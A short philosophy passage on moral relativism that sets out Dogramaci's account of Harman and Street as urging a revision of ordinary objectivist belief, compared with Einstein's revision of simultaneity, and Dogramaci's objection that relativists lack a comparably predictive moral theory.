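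Relativists can also accept that ordinary people are objectivists and argue that they should change their view. According to Dogramaci, neither Harman nor Street claims that relativism is built into the meaning of moral words. They think that people once took moral truth to be absolute and should now revise that belief, as physicists revised theirs about simultaneity. No survey of how people spoke about time before 1905 could have shown that Einstein was wrong. But Einstein's theory made precise predictions that experiments confirmed. Dogramaci objects that no one has produced a comparable theory of morality, so relativists still need some other reason for the revision.
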